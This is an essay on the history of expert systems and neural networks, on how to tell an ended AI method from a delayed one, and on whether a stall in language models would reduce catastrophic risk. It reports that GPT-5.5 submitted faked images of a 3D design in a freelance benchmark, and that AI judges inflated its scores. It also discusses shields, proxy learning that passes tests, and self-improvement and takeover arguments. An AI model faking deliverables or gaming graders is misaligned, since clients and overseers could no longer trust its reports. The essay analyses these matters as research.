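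Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, describe one way to save labour. A "concept bottleneck" model first decides which of a list of named concepts apply to a case, then bases its answer on those concepts alone. To identify a bird, it might first look for a red beak and webbed feet. People originally had to choose the concepts and label examples of each. In a newer version, pretrained models suggest the concepts and connect them to the network's internal patterns without hand-labelled examples. Marra and colleagues warn that this version may inherit the pretrained models' misunderstandings.

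The hard part is then checking the rules rather than writing them. Suppose a language model turns a hospital's treatment guidelines into 1,000 rules, 20 of them wrong. Someone who knows the field still has to find those 20, though this is much less work than writing 1,000 rules from interviews. Even a perfect set of rules would lack any knowledge that was never written into the guidelines. The hospital also has less reason to want the rules, because the model can answer questions directly from the guidelines.

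Rules are most worth extracting where somebody needs a guarantee. AAAI's panel describes systems that check a language model's answers against a set of rules and reject any that conflict with them, and says that Amazon's cloud-computing business already offers such checks. An insurer might use them to block chatbot answers that promise cover a policy excludes. These rules restrict the learned model's output, whereas MYCIN's rules produced the answers themselves.

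### Joining learned models to logic

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic methods. Some of its supporters think the combination has already succeeded. Marra and colleagues write that symbolic methods are "already central" to developing the leading models. Language models use theorem provers and other solvers while they work on a problem, and developers also use the results to train the models.

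This is a strong case for symbolic tools but a weak one for hand-built knowledge, because most of the tools contain very little knowledge. A SAT solver, for example, is much closer to an inference engine than to a knowledge base. It looks for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions at once, and it can handle millions of variables, but it contains no facts about medicine or computers.

People have to write more of the knowledge themselves when they want a system to obey particular rules. Marra and colleagues describe "shields", which check each action a learned system proposes and block or change any that would break a formal rule. Training can make a forbidden action unlikely, but a shield can rule it out if the system interprets its surroundings correctly.

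That condition is hard to meet. One of the paper's examples is a driving system with a rule to stop for a red light or a pedestrian. If its developers train it only on whether it stopped at the right times, it may learn to classify pedestrians as red lights. It will still pass every test, because the car must stop for both. If the developers then use the same system in an ambulance, which may cross a red light but must still stop for people, it could drive into a pedestrian even though both written rules were correct. MYCIN had less of this problem because a physician looked at the evidence and typed in "gram-negative".

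Computing time is the other main difficulty. A system with 30 uncertain yes-or-no facts may have to consider more than a billion combinations to calculate an exact probability, and each additional fact doubles the number. Faster hardware and approximate methods help, but Marra and colleagues say that some of the difficulty is inherent in the problems.

Supporters also hope that written rules will help programs handle unfamiliar cases. In some experiments, systems that combined rules with neural networks learned to add short numbers and then handled longer ones better than purely neural systems did. The combined systems also did better in similar tests with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs. These results are encouraging, but both tasks have short, complete rules, while expert systems failed on problems whose rules nobody could state completely.

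The best example given at the 2018 museum meeting was Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes cameras for self-driving cars. According to Feigenbaum, its chief executive said that safe driving also required a rule-based system, and that he had 600 people writing rules and planned to have 1,000. A staff of 1,000 would be ten times what DEC needed for all of its expert systems. The story is second-hand, and 600 is so many that some may have been labelling pictures for the learned part of the system.

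Belle and Marcus argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that making neural models larger will not be enough. They may be right, but a system that combined neural and symbolic methods would count as a return of hand-built knowledge only if people supplied much of that knowledge by hand. Marra and colleagues give a practical reason to doubt that neurosymbolic research has taken the lead. They advise academics not to compete with industry for the next "killer app", because private companies have much more data and computing power.

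### Instruction files for AI agents

Instruction files are the nearest thing to a revival of hand-written rules among ordinary users. These are text files in which many companies and programmers describe how they want their AI agents to work. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks with other software.

An AI customer-service agent might work from a file that includes the line "Refunds over $200 need a manager's approval." This could almost be a rule from a 1980s expert-system shell, and it has the same weakness. If the company raises the limit to $300 and nobody edits the file, the agent will keep applying the old limit. But the builders of an expert system would also have had to define a refund, a manager and an approval, and they might not have thought of a customer who asks for two $150 refunds on the same order. A language model has already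 learned what the words mean and may identify the two requests as a possible way around the limit. A few pages of instructions can therefore replace what would once have taken thousands of rules.

In exchange, the company loses some certainty, because an inference engine applies a rule every time its conditions are met, while an agent may overlook or misread an instruction. Researchers are trying to restore some control with ontologies, as in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (2026). That paper cites a review of 178 papers on agents that combine neural and symbolic methods, in which 44 percent of the papers dealt with representing knowledge and 35 percent with logic and reasoning.

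Instruction files are hand-built knowledge, since people write them line by line and have to keep them up to date. They may already be more common than expert-system rules ever were. But they are useless without a language model that has already learned enough to interpret them.

### The Riemann hypothesis and machine-written knowledge

Explicit and hand-built knowledge are easy to confuse because they were usually the same thing in the 1980s. Knowledge is explicit if a person or a program can read it statement by statement. People wrote MYCIN's explicit rules, while the program AQ11 learned its explicit rules about soybeans. A language model's learned knowledge is neither explicit nor hand-built.

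On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Alpöge worked on the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) calls the proof "AI-written".

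People could not have typed anything this long in a reasonable time. A "massive group project" in Lean, nearly all of it written by people, came to 35,600 lines, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts about mathematics on the social network Mastodon. The Riemann proof is almost 480 times as long.

However, the number of lines is a poor measure of how much knowledge a proof contains, and it is an even worse measure when a machine writes them than it was for Cyc. In another post, theHigherGeometer describes a Lean library of 240 million lines that checks the hypothesis only within a range where nobody had doubted it.

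Hand-built knowledge still played an important part in the proof. The 17 million lines rest directly on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which people have built up over years. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added the theory behind the hypothesis and a formal statement of it. A mistake in that statement could have meant that all 17 million lines proved the wrong thing, so experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully. After the release, the Lean community used two independent programs to confirm that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement. The human-written foundation is small by comparison. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists 175,187 compiled modules and 8,322 files from Mathlib.

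Mathematicians expect to keep building such foundations. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop where they spent five eight-hour days on the remaining steps of a proof of the prime number theorem. Later researchers can reuse the pieces they added to Lean's library. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that subject experts guide how these libraries are built and maintained.

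This looks a little like what Lenat wanted, with people writing a foundation and a machine extending it. But Claude learned most of its mathematical ability from data, not from Mathlib's definitions. Mathematics also has an advantage over most of Cyc's subjects, because a proof checker can reject a false step without an expert's help. People can therefore rely on millions of lines that nobody has read. Checking the logic of a new rule about bacteria isn't enough to show whether it is true, so somebody has to compare it with what happens to patients.

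## How can a method that has ended be told from one that is only delayed?

Expert systems began to lose their leading role in AI around 1987, 39 years ago. Neural networks took 43 years, from 1969 to 2012, to go from rejection to dominance. So the passage of 39 years doesn't by itself show that expert systems are finished.

### Delayed, ended and absorbed

A method leads if it is central to AI, meaning that the top research groups work on it and it receives most of the funding. The table shows what can happen to a method after it stalls.

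| Class | What has to be true | What would change the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed route | The method later leads again, on the same basic idea | Evidence that the later method rests on a different idea |
| Ended route | The method never leads again, because another method has taken over its goal | The method leads again |
| Absorbed technique | The method is an ordinary part of other software, and few people expect general AI from it | Leading groups expect general AI from it again, or developers stop using it |

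Calling a method "ended" is partly a prediction, because nobody can observe that it will never lead again. The prediction is reasonable only once another method has done much of what the first one promised. Until then, we can say only that the first method has stalled.

A method can also belong to two classes at once. Expert systems seem to have ended as a route to AI, but companies absorbed the technique. In the 1990s, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM), companies renamed it "business logic", and rules also became central to network security.

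Whether a method has ended or is only delayed depends on how broadly we describe its basic idea. The idea behind neural networks ended in 1969 if it is a single layer of adjustable connections, but it never really stalled if it is learning from data, which IBM's speech group worked on throughout the 1970s. Between these extremes, we can describe neural networks as many simple units joined by connections whose strengths a training procedure adjusts using examples. This description fits both the early machines and today's. A comparable description of expert systems is a knowledge base supplied by people and a separate inference engine.

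### The rejection and return of neural networks

In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell designed the Mark I Perceptron, a machine that learned to classify simple images. A 400-pixel camera fed 512 weights, which drove eight outputs. Training strengthened or weakened the weights to reduce mistakes. Rosenblatt said the perceptron was the first machine "capable of having original ideas".

A machine with only one layer of adjustable weights cannot learn some very simple tasks. Suppose it should output yes only when exactly one of two lights is on. It multiplies each light's signal by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. With both lights off the total is zero, so the threshold can't be below zero. Each light alone has to take the total above the threshold, so both together take it higher still, and the machine wrongly outputs yes. No choice of weights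 avoids this. Adding a middle layer solves the problem, because one unit can detect that at least one light is on, another can detect that both are, and the machine can output yes only when the first unit is active and the second is not.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose laboratory at MIT competed with the perceptron projects for money, proved limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Their proofs covered machines with one adjustable layer. For machines with more layers, they offered only an "intuitive judgment" that the extension was "sterile". Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) found that AI researchers nevertheless took the book as a case against the whole approach. They had some reason to, since attempts to train several layers had already failed in the 1960s, and some of the researchers who made them had moved to other work before the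 book came out.

By 1983 neural networks looked like a method that had ended. Elaine Rich's textbook of that year, which Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM, dismissed them in two sentences. Rich wrote that many attempts had been made to build learning programs from random networks, but "none of them have met with any degree of success", so the book would not discuss them further. The main competing textbook, by Patrick Winston, did not mention networks. A student who relied on Rich's book would have had little reason to try them, although Rich did not claim that they could never work.

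Three years later David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train several layers, using a procedure called backpropagation. The program compares the network's output with the correct answer, then works backward through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error. It then adjusts each connection slightly. Paul Werbos had developed a similar procedure in the 1970s but, according to Olazaran, met considerable resistance to using it for neural networks.

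NETtalk, an early neural network that learned to read English text aloud, can be compared fairly directly with hand-written rules. Sejnowski and Rosenberg built it in a single summer. It received seven letters at a time and learned to pronounce the middle one. After about 12 hours of training on a text of 1,024 words, it was 95 percent accurate on that text and 78 percent accurate on new text from the same speaker. In 1986, DEC's commercial program DECtalk, which used hand-written rules, was still better at the task but had needed much more expert labour. It had taken about 15 years of research, though its developer objected that the part comparable to NETtalk had taken only three.

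Olazaran cites an estimate that the number of neural-network researchers grew from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. By 1996 commercial machines were using networks to read the digits on cheques, but Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* that networks remained marginal until the 2010s. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students matched, within months, a speech-recognition system that a very large company had worked on for more than a decade. In 2012 AlexNet, which Hinton built with two students, easily won an image-recognition contest against programs that specialists had refined for years. Someone judging neural networks in 2005 could reasonably have thought that their comeback had already failed.

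### Three signs, tried on both cases

Three signs might distinguish a delayed method from one that has ended: whether general technical progress makes its limiting factor cheaper, whether a rival can reach the same goal, and whether a research community still works on it.

The best test is whether the resource that limits the method is getting cheaper. Neural networks needed computing power and examples, and both became cheaper for reasons that had little to do with AI. Winston, whose textbook had ignored networks, later said in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* that there were no impressive results "until computers grew up". AlexNet ran on graphics processors, a cheap source of computing power. Expert systems needed skilled people to write and maintain rules, and faster chips did not make their labor much cheaper.

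However, this sign is useful only to someone who knows what is limiting the method. Before 1986, networks also lacked a way to train several layers, which cheaper computers could not supply. DARPA wrongly assumed that expert systems mainly needed better hardware. People who believe in a stalled method can nearly always say that it is waiting for faster computers, and sometimes they are right.

A method with a more successful rival may only be delayed, as neural networks were. In the 1960s symbolic programs could prove theorems and solve puzzles, while researchers were working hard to get perceptrons to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) that people who took this as evidence against networks were assuming that thinking was more important than recognising patterns. Symbolic AI then struggled with speech, images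 and common sense, so much of AI's original goal was still unmet when networks returned.

Expert systems have a more successful rival in programs that learn from data. These programs took over speech recognition and translation, and language models now cover far more subjects than any set of hand-written rules. Because deep networks can learn directly from raw images and text, they also greatly reduced the work of preparing features, which Dhar called a new bottleneck. Whether a stalled method has ended therefore depends on whether a rival has done what it promised, and in 1983 no rival had done what neural networks promised.

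The survival of a research community does not show whether a method has ended or is only delayed. In the 1970s a small number of researchers in Europe, the United States and Japan kept working on neural networks, mostly to study the brain or psychology. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) write in *Neurons spike back* that symbolic researchers long mocked and ostracised the approach. James Anderson, one of the Americans who continued, had to rely on other people's grants. The field's links with its past were so weak that nobody recognised Bernard Widrow, a pioneer of the early 1960s, when he went to a conference on neural networks in 1986. He introduced himself after a speaker mentioned his work from 1963.

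Some people kept working on expert systems after the collapse, including the staff of Cycorp and researchers on knowledge acquisition. A method probably can't return if nobody is working on it, since somebody has to notice when conditions have changed. So a surviving community is close to necessary for a return, but it is only weak evidence that one will happen.

### What someone could have known in 1990

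Neural networks were visibly recovering by 1990. *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child*, in The Scientist, reports that even Papert conceded they had replaced AI as the favourite of computer science. Their future was much less clear. In 1988 Tomaso Poggio, a leading vision researcher at MIT, saw "a good possibility they will go the way of perceptrons". The Dreyfus brothers were more sympathetic, but wrote that networks might just be getting "a deserved chance to fail". In 1991 Olazaran predicted only that this time the dispute would not end with the rejection of either side.

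DARPA was cautious too. A study it sponsored led to a proposal for $390 million of research on networks over eight years, but the agency approved $33 million over 28 months. Its deputy director of research called the programme a gamble. DARPA was betting that large networks would do a lot on large problems, although small networks did little on small ones and it had no theory to justify the expectation. The bet was right, but the most dramatic evidence came 24 years later.

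The same observer had good reasons to doubt expert systems, including the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, the soybean results and the size of DEC's maintenance staff. The Dreyfus brothers already called symbolic AI a "degenerating research program", the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for a program that keeps patching its problems and stops producing new successes. But the market for shells was still growing.

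A careful forecaster in 1990 might therefore have predicted that hand-written rules would stay expensive and that machine learning would do better wherever records were plentiful. The same forecaster could hardly have foreseen how much text the web would supply or how useful graphics processors would be, and had little reason to expect one family of methods to take the lead in speech, images and language.

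Hindsight makes the pattern look clearer than it was. We identify computing power as the limit on networks because we know what happened when it became cheap. The winners of a dispute also tend to tell its history as if the losing method had never had a chance. In 1988 the Dreyfus brothers called this a "retrospective illusion" when describing symbolic researchers who thought networks had simply failed. Supporters of networks could now make the same mistake about rules.

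Olazaran argues that technical superiority results from the settling of a scientific dispute and so cannot cause it. This fits 1969 fairly well, because researchers treated proofs about single-layer networks as if they had settled the question for networks with several layers. It fits the 2012 contest badly, because the programs worked on the same task and anyone could compare their scores. The case against hand-written rules is strongest in fields that had open tests like this, such as speech recognition.

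### If machines can write the rules

The hardest objection to answer is that the limit that stopped expert systems may be disappearing. They stalled because people had to write and maintain the rules, and language models can now draft rules with very little human effort. If the limit is disappearing, the best sign for telling an ended method from a delayed one no longer counts against expert systems, and they may only be delayed.

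The objection is partly right. In 2015 it was reasonable to say that nothing in sight would greatly reduce the work of producing rules, but it no longer is. People still have to check machine-written rules in fields such as medicine, though that may also come to take less work. The case that expert systems have ended for good is therefore weaker than it was ten years ago.

But language models, which made rules easy to produce, are themselves the rival of hand-built knowledge and can often do the job without rules. Neural networks did not face this problem, because their rivals were not the source of cheap computing, and nothing else had taken over their goal by the time computing became cheap. Some products will still need rules, for example to guarantee that a program obeys a policy, but that does not give the leading groups a reason to expect rules to lead to general AI.

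For the method to regain its central place in AI, two conditions would have to be met. First, the system's knowledge would have to be in its rules. Suppose a language model writes two million medical rules, and engineers then switch the model off. If an inference engine can still use the rules to diagnose patients as well as the best learned systems, the knowledge is in the rules. If it can't, or if the model does just as well without the rules, the rules are secondary. Second, the leading groups would have to build their most general systems this way, and most of the money would have to go to such systems. A large market for programs that check a chatbot's answers against company policy would meet neither condition.

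If rule-based systems returned, it would also matter who supplied the rules. If people wrote or corrected a large part of them, hand-built knowledge would have been only delayed. If machines wrote nearly all of them, the return of the knowledge base and the inference engine would not show that writing knowledge by hand had only been delayed. Most supporters of expert systems would probably still see it as a vindication, and they would have a point, because Feigenbaum's main claim was about the importance of knowledge, not about who wrote it down.

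### How little two cases can prove

One of these two methods came back and the other has not, but we can learn almost nothing from two cases about how often stalled methods return. Even if they were a random sample of all stalled AI methods, one return out of two would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent.

Neural networks and expert systems are not a random sample of AI methods. People remember them because each led the field at some point, but there were others, such as artificial life, which included robots modelled on simple animals and programs that evolve. In a 1996 textbook, the philosopher Andy Clark listed it as one of the three main approaches to AI, alongside symbolic AI and neural networks. Haigh says that it then "fizzled" as a unified field. Counting more cases like this would probably lower the share of methods that return, but nobody has a complete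 list. The outcomes for neural networks and expert systems are also connected, since the success of neural networks is a large part of why expert systems did not come back.

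## What would this precedent say about a stall in language models?

Language models showed no sign of stalling in December 2026. One measure is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. For most of the problems, mathematicians spent several weeks on a small piece of research, then turned the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. When the test came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent, and Epoch AI wrote that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

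Between the two scores, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven, so they come from different versions of the test. The revision explains little of the gain, because at launch models had solved only three problems across all their attempts, which is less than a tenth of the 31 problems that never changed.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It has 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, half of which took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent produced acceptable work for 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025 and 16.1 percent in July 2026, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2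 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3 percent for the company's new model.

Some of the gain by July came from the software around the model. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. The winning model also had a spending limit of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. The scores therefore reflect more than the models themselves, but they still rose from one project in 40 to about two in five in 13 months.

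### The argument from precedent

Progress could still stop later. Someone who expects it to might use expert systems to argue as follows:

1. Expert systems met a limit that was built into their method.
2. That limit ended them as a route to general AI.
3. Language models may have a built-in limit too.
4. So a stall could end their route as well.

This argument is about technology and by itself implies nothing about danger. To conclude that a stall would greatly reduce the risk of a catastrophe, such as an AI permanently taking control from people, we need a fifth premise, which is that the danger depends on this one method.

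### What stopped expert systems

Haigh supports the first premise in Communications of the ACM, observing that companies bought software to automate expertise and then had to hire new experts to maintain it. Senator adds that expert systems could not learn, lacked common sense and coped badly with incomplete information. They also often did only a small part of a professional's job. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a physician's day, so even a perfect diagnostic program would have saved little time.

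Gill's survey is the main evidence against a built-in limit, because it found that companies usually dropped their systems for managerial reasons. Cycorp also denies that the method had a fixed limit and says it only needed more time and many technical advances. But Gill studied why companies stopped using particular programs, many of which worked well, not whether hand-written rules could lead to general AI. As a route to general AI, hand-written rules do seem to have had a built-in limit, because a program's knowledge could grow only as fast as people wrote it.

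The second premise is incomplete. Expert systems stalled because of the work of writing rules, but the hand-built approach ended because programs that learn from data replaced it in pursuing the same goal.

No rival has overtaken language models, which weakens the comparison with expert systems. If the models stalled tomorrow, people could reasonably call the method stuck, but it would be too early to say it had ended.

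### Is there a comparable limit on language models?

The most plausible candidate is the difficulty of training models for work that a computer cannot check. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The result of a verifiable task is easy to check, as when a program must pass a set of tests. Research is more open-ended, because someone has to judge whether a question was worth asking and whether the answer is convincing. When Kapoor and his colleagues had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote.

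The gap may come from how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training software strengthens whatever led to high scores. If a computer can do the scoring, a developer can run millions of attempts cheaply. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, says that this kind of training has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to use where success is less well defined.

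The same article describes new tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR estimates a task's difficulty by how long people need to complete it. By its original measure, the length of task that the best models could complete was doubling every four months. In its update, METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when it had models design new evaluations of AI, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

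Developers could try a second AI as the judge. The Center for AI Safety, which created the Remote Labor Index with Scale AI, tested this and found that AI judges gave one model, GPT-5.5, nearly three times the score that people gave it. In one project, according to Xinzhiyuan, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a three-dimensional design, and a reviewer could discover this only by opening the design file. If a judge that missed the fakes had supplied the training scores, the model would have learned to fake more pictures.

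So progress on open-ended work may be limited by the time of people who can tell good work from bad. This resembles the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck but could be much less severe. Suppose, as a guess, that training a model for open-ended projects took a million attempts, and that a person needed an hour to judge each one. At 1,800 hours a year, the judging would take about 556 person-years, a little over a quarter of what Liu estimates Cyc has used. Companies that spend billions of dollars on computing could afford that. The true number of attempts might be far higher, and the best judges would be scarce, but a model could also use what it learned from one judgment on many other tasks, whereas a rule in XCON was useful only for configuring DEC's computers.

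Training on verifiable tasks may also help with other tasks. The Remote Labor Index is the best sign of this, because people judge the results and the top score has risen about 16-fold. But its projects come with a client's instructions, so they are less open-ended than choosing what to research.

Epoch AI has tested models on something closer to a whole job. It gave them tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged their work by the standard it expects of people. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models scored 65 percent on average. In an earlier trial, AI had failed every task that one of the group's researchers tried to hand over. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of ability, and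 none met the standard for an employee.

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that people who forecast from benchmarks have been badly misled. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares their forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths estimated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and Naam found that the gap was widening.

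AI has a history of demonstrations that looked more general than they were. Haigh describes SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote around 1971 that answered typed English questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks. Researchers hoped it would lead to programs that understood language more generally, but it did not. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program never worked reliably even with blocks. Today's tests are harder to stage, particularly when they use projects that freelancers have already been paid to do. But Hong and colleagues warn that developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark, much as schools coach students for an exam.

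All this is good evidence of a gap, but not yet of a limit. If there were a limit, we would expect scores on open-ended work to level off while scores on verifiable work kept rising. So far, both have risen. Naam found that OpenAI's internal figure grew from June to October, though more slowly than forecast. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their chasm is not a prediction of a stall.

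Others, including Belle and Marcus, think the method has a limit. But recent forecasts about particular tests have underestimated progress, as Epoch AI's did in mathematics.

### Three ways a boom can end

Senator proposes that a boom in AI can end in disillusionment, realism or explosion. In disillusionment, expectations prove too high, so funding dries up and companies shut down their pilot projects. Senator puts expert systems in this group. In realism, the boom deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can and can't do, and the technology becomes one component of larger systems. In an explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did. Senator thinks realism is the best outcome but says it is "not inconceivable" that language models will lead to an explosion.

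The paper dates from soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. Senator says the release had made people more sceptical that ever larger models would lead to general intelligence. Senator cites a survey in which 78 percent of organisations used AI for at least one purpose, but also a study that found 95 percent of companies' generative-AI pilots were failing. The later results from mathematics and the Remote Labor Index make disillusionment with the technology look less likely than it did then.

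Senator's three endings describe what happens to a boom, not to a method. The internet hype of the late 1990s also collapsed, but people kept using the internet and it became more important. Investors in AI could likewise lose a lot of money while the models kept improving.

A technical stall might also damage language models less than it damaged expert systems. Customers who gave up on writing rules had little reason to keep a shell. A language model that never improved could still translate documents, write programs and complete some freelance projects. Companies would probably keep using it, just as they kept using relational databases, even if nobody expected it to become generally intelligent.

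A stall could also have causes outside the method. Senator worries that companies racing to be first will deploy AI without understanding the risks, that a disaster will follow, and that governments will respond with sweeping regulation while funding disappears. If progress stopped for that reason, the collapse of expert systems would be a poor guide to what came next, because the method would not have reached a limit. Research could resume when the rules or the politics changed.

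### Does the danger depend on language models?

Some arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe would be much weaker if language models stalled. Others would hardly change.

| Argument | What it depends on | Effect of a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Ever larger language models will become more capable than people | Continued gains from size | Much weaker |
| AI agents will automate AI research, and progress will accelerate | Models that are good enough at research | Weaker, unless they were already good enough |
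| Criminals or hostile states will misuse AI | Models that already exist | Little change |
| Any AI far more capable than people could be impossible to control | Somebody eventually building one, by any method | More time, but the same danger |

Senator connects the first of these to scaling. If researchers reached general intelligence by making current models larger, Senator writes, the danger would be a superhuman intelligence that threatened humanity. Someone who worries only about this route could take real comfort from a lasting stall. Senator also mentions misuse, such as sophisticated attacks and attempts to cause social unrest. That danger would remain after a stall because people would still have the models.

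The last argument doesn't depend on how the AI works. A stall in language models would be evidence against it only if the stall showed that no method could ever produce such an AI, and the failure of one method can't show that. Expert systems, for example, fell far short of their supporters' hopes, but another method later achieved many of those hopes.

Some of the best-known arguments against a catastrophe don't depend on the method either. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but did not act like a separate species. They and Bommasani now argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in the technology. A stall would not prove them right, because they never said the technology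 would stop improving. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) adds that this view holds unless there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Cyc

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it outpaced everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. They disagreed about Cyc for much the same reasons as they did about the speed of self-improvement.

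Yudkowsky expected one AI to go from modest ability to far beyond human ability within weeks or even hours. Suppose programmers give an AI the task of inventing a better procedure for storing its own memories. If it succeeds, it can put the new procedure into its own code and use it on the next problem, whereas scientists who invent better ways of working can't rewrite their own brains.

He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.9994 new neutrons on average, the reaction dies out, and if each produces 1.0006, it grows. Starting with 1,000 neutrons, 10,000 rounds would leave two or three in the first case and about 400,000 in the second. An AI slightly too weak to keep improving itself might therefore look very similar to one just strong enough, until the second began to improve rapidly.

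Hanson thought that minds, like cities, have too many interdependent parts for anyone to redesign them all at once. A city works well because people have got many details right, so nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to make one suddenly far better than the others. He also pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked documents in 1968. Engelbart wanted to build tools that would help the team build better tools. The ideas were right, but the team did not get far ahead of others, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought the team didn't get further ahead because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community.

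Cyc was consistent with this view. Lenat thought AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Hanson found this reasonable, and he admired the size and scope of what Lenat's team had collected. If knowledge mattered more than a program's basic design, a new design was less likely to cause a sudden leap. Cyc also seemed to Hanson to have only a small fraction of common sense, so he saw little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

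Yudkowsky called almost all of Cyc's contents "fake knowledge". He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as before. Cyc's statement that dogs have four legs would become something like `(x17 x52 x8 x33 4)`, and only the number would have any connection with the world. Hanson replied that people would fail this test too, because nobody could hold a conversation if every word they heard or spoke became a random one.

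The test is unfair in one way, since Cyc could still draw the same conclusions from the renamed statements. But it does show that Cyc lacked its programmers' knowledge of what a dog was and had only the relations they had written down.

Later events supported Yudkowsky's view of Cyc over Hanson's. Hanson had expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot was nearly as important as Lenat thought. Language models did need an enormous amount of knowledge, but they learned it from ordinary text. By 2011 Hanson accepted that Lenat might have collected the wrong content or put it in the wrong form.

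The question of speed is less settled. Language models have improved over several years, at several competing companies, using a great deal of hardware. This is closer to what Hanson expected than to one machine leaping ahead in a few weeks, although it doesn't rule out such a leap later. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer of 2008 could run a mind about as capable as a person's, which suggested that the right design mattered much more than computing power.

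A similar disagreement continues over AI research. AI will probably improve itself slowly if judging research takes scarce human expertise, but the cycle Yudkowsky described is easier to imagine if a computer can score most of the research. The evidence is mixed. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, but in METR's other tests that month, AI designed no useful evaluations.

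Yudkowsky expected AI to become dangerous even though he thought Cyc was hopeless, and this is the most important point for the argument from precedent. He wrote that he would not fear Cyc even if it had a million programmers and a computer the size of the moon. His argument depended only on somebody eventually finding a method that worked.

### Vinge's essay of 1993

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made another argument of this kind while expert systems were in decline. In March 1993, two months after Symbolics filed for bankruptcy, he presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored conference. He predicted that within 30 years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon after.

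Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise, without relying on expert systems or any other way of programming a computer. A computer could become intelligent, a large network could do so together with its users, people could become closely linked to computers, or biologists could find ways to improve the human brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades. Once something more intelligent than people existed, Vinge expected it to create still more intelligent successors at an increasing pace.

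The collapse of expert systems was therefore almost no evidence against Vinge's argument. It would have been much stronger evidence if computer chips had stopped improving. Vinge described a levelling-off in hardware as a sign that his prediction might fail, but chips kept improving.

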